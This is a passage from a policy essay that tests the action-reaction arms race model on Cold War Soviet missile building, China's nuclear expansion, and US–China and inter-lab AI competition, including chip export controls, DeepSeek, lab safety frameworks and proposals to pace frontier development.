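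In Richardson's terms, the Soviet Union had a large h, and its reaction coefficient was small for missile numbers but substantial for technology. A single test on total spending would combine the two reactions.

The interviews also contain evidence of reaction. Nearly all the Soviet participants said they had believed the United States was preparing for a first strike, and they pointed to its accurate missiles with several warheads. By the early 1980s, Soviet analysts estimated that accuracy and other improvements had tripled the effective power of the American arsenal. General Andrian Danilevich, who had advised the chief of the General Staff on doctrine, said the Soviet Union wanted more ICBMs because it believed the United States meant to keep its lead. Fear of the United States may have set the general aim while the factories determined how many missiles followed, since leaders who felt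 threatened had little reason to refuse what industry offered.

This evidence relies on memory, which is an obvious weakness. Vitalii Kataev, a senior Communist Party adviser on the defence industry, cited the American MX missile as a threat from the mid-1960s. When Hines objected that the programme began in the 1970s, Kataev insisted that Soviet intelligence had reported the name possibly as early as 1963. Hines could not check such claims against Soviet documents, because almost all of those from after 1963 were closed to him. Andrew Marshall, who sponsored the study, was not entirely persuaded that the defence industry had determined the size of the force. But officers and industrialists had been rivals, and people from both camps agreed that the officers usually lost.

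### Was the Soviet build-up a delayed response?

Harold Brown's remark that the Soviets built up their forces regardless of what the United States did became a favourite argument against the claim that American restraint would encourage restraint by others. In the version he gave Congress in 1979, he said that Soviet spending had shown "no response to U.S. restraint". Trachtenberg and colleagues report that many of the former American officials they interviewed quoted the remark. The researchers found no evidence that American restraint had ever led to restraint by others, though they accept that American and Soviet forces influenced each other.

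Taken literally, Brown's remark means that the Soviet Union built weapons regardless of what the United States did, so American building did not cause the Soviet build-up. Spending figures from the 1960s are consistent with this. Richard Foster of the Stanford Research Institute wrote in 1969 that Soviet spending on strategic forces had risen to $16–18 billion a year while American spending had fallen to $8–9 billion.

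But a slow Soviet reaction would produce the same figures. The United States built most of its ICBMs and submarine missiles in the first half of the 1960s and then stopped adding launchers. The Soviet ICBM force grew fastest between 1965 and 1971. If a Soviet response took five to ten years to deploy, the Soviet Union would have been building fastest just when the United States was building little or nothing new. Michael Krepon allows for something like this at Arms Control Wonk, writing that "different time lines" for new weapons ensured that each side took steps to compensate.

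Danilevich's testimony about the American lead supports this reading, and so does the long time it takes to build missiles. But the domestic explanation predicts the same timing. Brezhnev had just replaced a leader who cancelled weapons, and the reorganisation of the defence industry began in 1965. Production might well have surged after that date even if the Americans had built nothing.

The period after the Soviet Union caught up is a better test. By 1971 it had more ICBM launchers than the United States, and it went on to build new missiles with more warheads. A simple wish to match the United States cannot explain this. Fear might, because according to Hines, Soviet strategists thought the nuclear balance was stable only when one side was clearly superior, and they wanted to be that side. The Soviet Union was also responding to American MIRVs by then. An arms control agreement froze the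 number of launchers in 1972, so we cannot know whether the Soviet Union would have stopped adding them on its own.

The delayed-response reading is plausible for the catching-up of the later 1960s but less convincing for what followed. It also needs a limit on the delay. Almost any build-up comes after an earlier one by a rival, so the reading cannot be proved wrong if the delay can be any length.

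### China's nuclear expansion

The same argument about delay has come up over China. For decades China kept a small nuclear force and did not try to match the American or Soviet arsenals, which is a problem for any model in which large arsenals automatically produce large responses. By 2022 it had built hundreds of ICBM silos in its western desert, and the US Department of Defense expected it to have at least 1,000 deliverable warheads by 2030, four or five times as many as before.

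The political scientist Matthew Kroenig considers four explanations for China's nuclear build-up in the Atlantic Council's *Arms Racing Under Nuclear Tripolarity* (2022). The first is that China fears an American first strike could destroy most of its missiles and American defences could shoot down the rest, so it is building enough to be sure it can retaliate. This would be a reaction in McNamara's sense. The other three are a new strategy of targeting enemy nuclear forces, a wish to deter the United States from defending Taiwan, and President Xi Jinping's ambition to have a superpower's military.

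Kroenig doubts the first explanation. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 and had a limited national missile defence by 2005, and he asks why China would have waited two decades to respond. He also points out that fixed silos are easy to find and attack, so they are a poor way to protect a force.

Neither objection is decisive. China may be responding to defences it expects in the future, and Kroenig accepts this explanation for some of Russia's new weapons, even though he thinks current American defences could not seriously weaken a Russian attack. As for the silos, an attacker has to use warheads on each one. Perkovich and Vaddi (2021), in *Proportionate Deterrence*, describe the same logic in the American force, which puts a single warhead on each ICBM so that an enemy must use more than one warhead to destroy each missile.

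Perkovich and Vaddi, who wrote before the new silos became public, take the possibility of reaction more seriously. They describe Russia's new weapons as part of an "action-reaction dynamic" with the United States and NATO, and treat the risk of provoking Russia or China as a central question for American missile defence. In their view, both countries see American conventional weapons, missile defences and nuclear forces as parts of a plan to disarm them.

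The strongest argument against the view that China is reacting to the United States comes from Costlow and colleagues. They note that the American nuclear stockpile has shrunk by more than 80 per cent since the fall of the Berlin Wall, and that the Biden administration showed no interest in expanding missile defences for American territory. China expanded its arsenal anyway, which they attribute to a decision by Xi. The smaller stockpile counts against a simple reaction to American warhead numbers. It is weaker evidence about whether Chinese leaders fear that their own missiles would not survive an attack, since accurate conventional weapons and better defences could increase that fear while the stockpile shrinks.

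The timing suggests an internal decision, and the concern about survival may have been one reason for it. Outsiders cannot say how much each contributed without evidence of what Chinese leaders discussed.

Reaction is easier to find on the American side. Kroenig accepts that, in direct response to Russia, the United States developed a low-yield warhead for its submarine missiles and planned a nuclear-armed cruise missile for its ships and submarines. He expects that the United States will probably have to enlarge its nuclear forces because of China's expansion, and thinks that whether a race follows would depend on how Russia and China respond. Costlow and colleagues also want American forces to take account of what China and Russia build. These critics therefore want the United States to respond to China's programmes, even though they reject the idea that American programmes drive them.

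## The model in arguments about AI: the United States and China, and competing labs

American officials who speak of an AI race usually present the United States as the side that has to respond. The White House called its AI plan of July 2025 "Winning the Race". Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, has said that "speed wins" in military AI, and that moving too slowly is a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI systems that do not reliably do what people intend. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) quote these statements and argue that such talk can bring about the danger it warns of, because each country takes the other's investment as a sign of hostile intent and invests more.

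In McNamara's cycle, the actions were new missiles and missile defences. In AI, an action could be the release of a stronger model, a large new group of data centres or a ban on selling advanced chips. Rivals can test a released model, but they have to guess what a lab is training. They might respond by training a stronger model, copying the one they have seen, subsidising their own chipmakers or relaxing safety rules. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) predicts a more hostile response, in which states disable a rival's AI project before that rival can gain a decisive lead.

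Arbel and Tokson use the term "security dilemma", which in international relations means that one state's defensive measures look like threats to another. They do not mention McNamara's model, so applying the four claims to AI is an interpretation, and the fit is imperfect. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), scholars tend to agree that AI competition as a whole is not an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology, though it could include an arms race in military uses.

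### Three views of the competition

Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl argued in *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022) that racing provokes the rival and rests on inflated fears. They compared warnings of an "AI gap" with China to the missile gap and to the Manhattan Project. American scientists built the atomic bomb because they feared Germany would do so first, but Hitler had decided against a crash programme in June 1942. The Soviet Union then stole secrets from the American project, which brought the Soviet bomb forward. Belfield and Ruhl accept that the scientists were right to start, given what they knew. They want better intelligence, and they warn that AI progress is easy to fake.

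Alvin Graylin, a technology executive who has worked for decades in both countries, rejects the argument that China will not slow down if the United States does. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, he points out that China already regulates AI more heavily than the United States. Chinese regulators have checked at least 700 models before release. This shows that China accepts some limits for its own reasons, including control over political content, but not that it would follow an American example.

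Others take the opposite view and apply Harold Brown's remark about the Soviet Union to China and AI. They argue that China will press on whatever the United States does, so slowing down would only lose ground. Vice President JD Vance has warned that an American pause for safety could leave Americans "all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, reports that in May 2026 President Trump postponed an order on voluntary reviews of new models, saying that it might get in the way of the American lead over China. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that China would sign an agreement and break it, while American companies would be legally bound to comply. They want the United States to deny China the technology and develop its own as fast as it can.

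*Counter considerations on AI arms races* points out that supporters of racing can accept that China would speed up in response to the United States and still think racing worthwhile, if they expect the winner to gain a decisive advantage.

Other writers doubt that the two countries are in the same race. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, argues in Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) that they compete in several fields, including models, computing power, technical standards and robots, and that each may end up leading in some of them. In Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026), the China specialist Kyle Chan says American labs focus on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any mental task a human can, while China mostly wants to use AI in factories, hospitals and government. If so, a stronger American model gives China less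 reason to respond.

Wohlstetter also denied that there was a race, and he used the argument to defend a new missile defence system against critics who feared it would start one. Arbel and Tokson use the same argument to support safety rules when others worry about losing a race. The claim does not determine which policy to support. Kahl wants the United States to work with China on shared risks but also sees dangers in selling it advanced chips.

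### Chip controls and China's response

American export controls are the best test of whether China reacts, because they have clear dates and a clear target. The United States imposed sweeping controls in October 2022, partly to slow China's progress in AI, according to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*. Graylin, who was working in China when various American sanctions took effect, told the Council on Foreign Relations that the next day his friends in the chip industry got calls from the Chinese government offering money and help finding customers. Later rules made data centres buy some of their chips from Chinese makers. His account is second-hand, but it describes a direct link from an American action to a Chinese decision, which a statistical test on yearly budgets could not show.

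Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the company that makes the Claude models, makes the main counter-argument, which is that China launched its Made in China 2025 strategy and a national chip investment fund years before the controls. Anthropic competes with Chinese labs and wants tighter controls, so it has an interest in the answer, but the dates do show that China had motives of its own. They don't show whether the controls strengthened those motives. Chan thinks they did, by giving China a strong incentive to build an entire chip industry at home, even as they slow Chinese labs now. His colleague David Edelman, a former White House official, asks whether Xi Jinping would have found enough domestic support for such a costly project without the controls, and says that "we may never know".

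In December 2025 the United States partly reversed course when Trump allowed Nvidia to sell the H200, its second most powerful AI chip, to approved customers in China. The Chinese government required companies to get permission before buying it. Graylin reports in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that Nvidia had apparently sold none there by the following spring. Anthropic had expected something like this in its response to the July 2025 plan, *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*, which said that selling chips to China would not divert the Communist Party from self-reliance.

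The episode counts against the restraint claim, since China kept pursuing independence after the United States relaxed a restriction. It does not show that China would have done so if the controls had never existed. A government that has lost its supply once has reason to fear losing it again, and a permission that Washington can withdraw does little to reassure it. Richardson's equations leave out this possibility because they treat cuts and increases alike.

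Graylin sees China's refusal to buy the H200 chip as evidence that it is not racing to AGI. He says the H200 is about twice as good as Huawei's chips, so a government desperate to reach AGI first would have bought it.

### DeepSeek and the plans of 2025

On 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons through a problem before answering. A week later, Nvidia lost about $589 billion of market value in a day, according to Dodge and Hochberg, who say Claude largely wrote the section that reports the loss.

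R1 was partly a reaction to o1, the first reasoning model from the American company OpenAI, released four months earlier. OpenAI kept its methods secret, but Arbel and Tokson argue that competitors learned from the release itself that the approach worked, and redirected their efforts towards it. Graylin adds that American chip controls forced DeepSeek to make its models more efficient. But he traces the company's move into AI to a Chinese decision to limit computer-driven trading. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund that had bought about a thousand AI chips, and the limits left the fund without a use for them.

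It is harder to find an American policy that R1 caused. OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a $500 billion data centre project, on 21 January, the day after R1's release, but they must have begun planning it earlier. Before the market fell, Trump had also ordered officials to change policies that might slow AI development. The "Winning the Race" plan came six months later, and by Dodge and Hochberg's count it mentions China only twice. Edelman thinks that in the United States the idea of a race justifies policies after the fact more than it drives them.

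China published its own AI action plan days after the American one, and Dodge and Hochberg call it "Beijing's response". The gap is again too short for one plan to have caused the other. China's plan also called for international cooperation, whereas the model predicts a matching build-up. Dodge and Hochberg suspect, though, that China wants rules to slow the United States while China catches up.

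### How far behind is China?

Wohlstetter compared 51 forecasts with the missiles the Soviet Union later deployed, but nobody has collected a comparable set of forecasts for AI. There are several estimates of how far behind Chinese models were at a given time, including one by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, quoted in Maginative's *Anthropic's CEO Defends U.S. Export Controls*.

| Date | Who made or reported the estimate | American lead |
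|---|---|---|
| Undated earlier estimate | Graylin | 12–14 months |
| Early 2025 | Amodei, on DeepSeek | 7–10 months |
| Spring 2026 | Graylin | 2–3 months |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | At least several months |
| June 2026 | Edelman | 3, 6 or 18 months, depending on whom one asks |

These figures suggest that anyone who once expected China to stay a year behind overestimated its lag. The forecasters whom Wohlstetter checked had similarly underestimated their rival. The case of DeepSeek also suggests that China was underestimated, since according to Graylin neither government knew much about the company's work before January 2025.

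Some warnings in the other direction cannot be checked yet. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an American government panel, said that without action the United States would probably lose its lead to China within a decade, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'*. That decade has five years left, and the United States did act, so even a continued American lead would not prove the commission wrong.

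The answer also depends on the measure, as it did for nuclear forces. Kahl estimates that the United States has roughly 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power and China around 10 per cent. Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei produces only 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. China is therefore much further behind in chips than in models. Anthropic attributes this difference partly to smuggled chips and distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. Graylin doubts that copying accounts for most Chinese advances, since researchers in China publish more than 40 per cent of the world's AI papers.

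### Do AI companies react to each other?

Reactions between companies are easier to find than reactions between governments. According to Arbel and Tokson, Meta reportedly set up war rooms after R1 came out to work out how DeepSeek had done it. Amodei (2026), who leads one of the main labs, also accepts in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that his lab's success speeds up others, writing that being ahead "accelerates the field".

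Some AI companies' safety policies have allowed for reactions to rivals. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework said that the company might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed and publicly announce the adjustment. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 had a similar clause, on the reasoning that Anthropic would add little to a danger that a rival was already creating. These clauses show that both companies expected a rival's behaviour to matter to their own safeguards, but they are not evidence that either company has lowered its safeguards.

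AI companies also have strong reasons to build that do not depend on a rival, including profit and belief in the technology. The political scientist Karpf notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while describing a potential market of $30 trillion. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei writes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. A company with these motives would keep building without competitors, just as Soviet missile factories kept producing for internal reasons. Competition probably affects how fast companies build more than whether they build.

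### How AI differs from missiles

Expense is part of the drag in Richardson's equations, since missiles cost a government money and earn it nothing. AI models weaken this drag because they bring in revenue that pays for the next round of development. Rising costs still exert some drag. Graylin estimates that the cost of a gigawatt of data centres has risen from $10–12 billion to $45–50 billion in two or three years.

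AI also spreads faster than missile technology. Arbel and Tokson cite Anthropic's report that three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. Copying makes it harder to tell whether China is reacting to the United States, because a Chinese model can improve after an American release even if nobody in China has decided to try harder. It also weakens the argument that the United States would only lose ground by slowing down. If Chinese labs stay close by copying American models, as Anthropic says, slower American progress would slow them too, though they would still catch up somewhat.

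McNamara could say how many warheads were enough for deterrence, but there is no agreed measure of how much AI capability is enough. Arbel and Tokson point out that AI development also has no end point, so a government that wants to stay ahead can never stop. China may have set itself a lower goal than staying ahead, if Chan is right that it mainly wants AI good enough to use throughout its economy.

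Restraint depends most on the number of competitors. The Cold War had two main ones, while Ferguson counts around five companies in the AI race, or at most a dozen. If one company slows down and only some of the others follow, the rest can take its customers.

### Bets on restraint

Whether a rival would match restraint depends on what it could gain by racing alone. Graylin compares the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, with the Stag Hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag together or a hare alone, and each prefers to hunt the stag if they trust the other to help. Graylin treats superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, as the stag. The analogy fits badly because the United States does not need China's help to build superintelligence. It works better if the stag is safe development, which does require both countries.

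The payoffs below are invented to show how much trust this would take.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 4 | 0 |
| You race | 3 | 2 |

If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so holding back is better when *p* is above two-thirds. If racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, racing is always better in a single round, and the game becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma. Much of the disagreement about AI is over how much racing alone is worth. People who expect the winner to dominate permanently put the value high, while those who expect a lead to last a few months, or fear losing control of the technology, put it low. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) takes the second view, arguing that a race to superintelligence brings such a danger of conflict that mutual restraint serves every state.

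Most current proposals try to raise *p* through rules and inspection rather than by example. According to IFP, a Washington think tank, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed the open letter "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026. They asked the American government to build the capacity to slow automated AI research through international coordination, and did not ask their employers to slow down alone.

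Under Amodei's November 2026 plan, Anthropic will unilaterally wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, reports that Anthropic is also delaying the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, and that Amodei proposes a legally required waiting period of 60 to 90 days. The gap between the two waiting periods suggests how little a company will risk when it cannot be sure that others will follow. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14 days hopelessly inadequate.

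Even voluntary oversight has met resistance in Washington. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI "czar", opposed the May order on reviews of new models, according to Ferguson. Amodei writes that Anthropic's support for regulation has also drawn accusations of "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies shape the rules to suit themselves. That objection is about who would benefit from enforced restraint, so it would apply even if every competitor complied. Karpf shares some of this distrust, but he thinks companies racing for market share need outside rules and objects to letting the industry write them.

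An American law would not bind China. Amodei wants to seek coordinated restraint with China while maintaining pressure through export controls. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, would go further. He thinks making AI safe will take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead allows, and so requires a deal with China. He proposes that the United States pause first to show that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China seems determined to race anyway, he thinks the United States should resume, as slowly as it can without losing.

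This comes closer to testing the restraint claim than anything either government has tried. But a pause would reveal little unless American officials could tell whether Chinese labs had slowed down, and Dodge and Hochberg think they could not. The same AI model can draft a legal brief and plan a cyberattack, and there is nothing like a missile silo for inspectors to count.

The AI dialogue that the two governments agreed to in September 2026 could help with this problem, much as Rathjens hoped in 1969 that better information would weaken the nuclear cycle. Before the talks, the Center for American Progress advised against expecting a treaty but urged both sides to discuss how to moderate the speed of development. IFP wants them to prepare verification methods. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that even willing governments might struggle, because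 neither yet has one institution with the ability to test models, authority over national security and access to top leaders.
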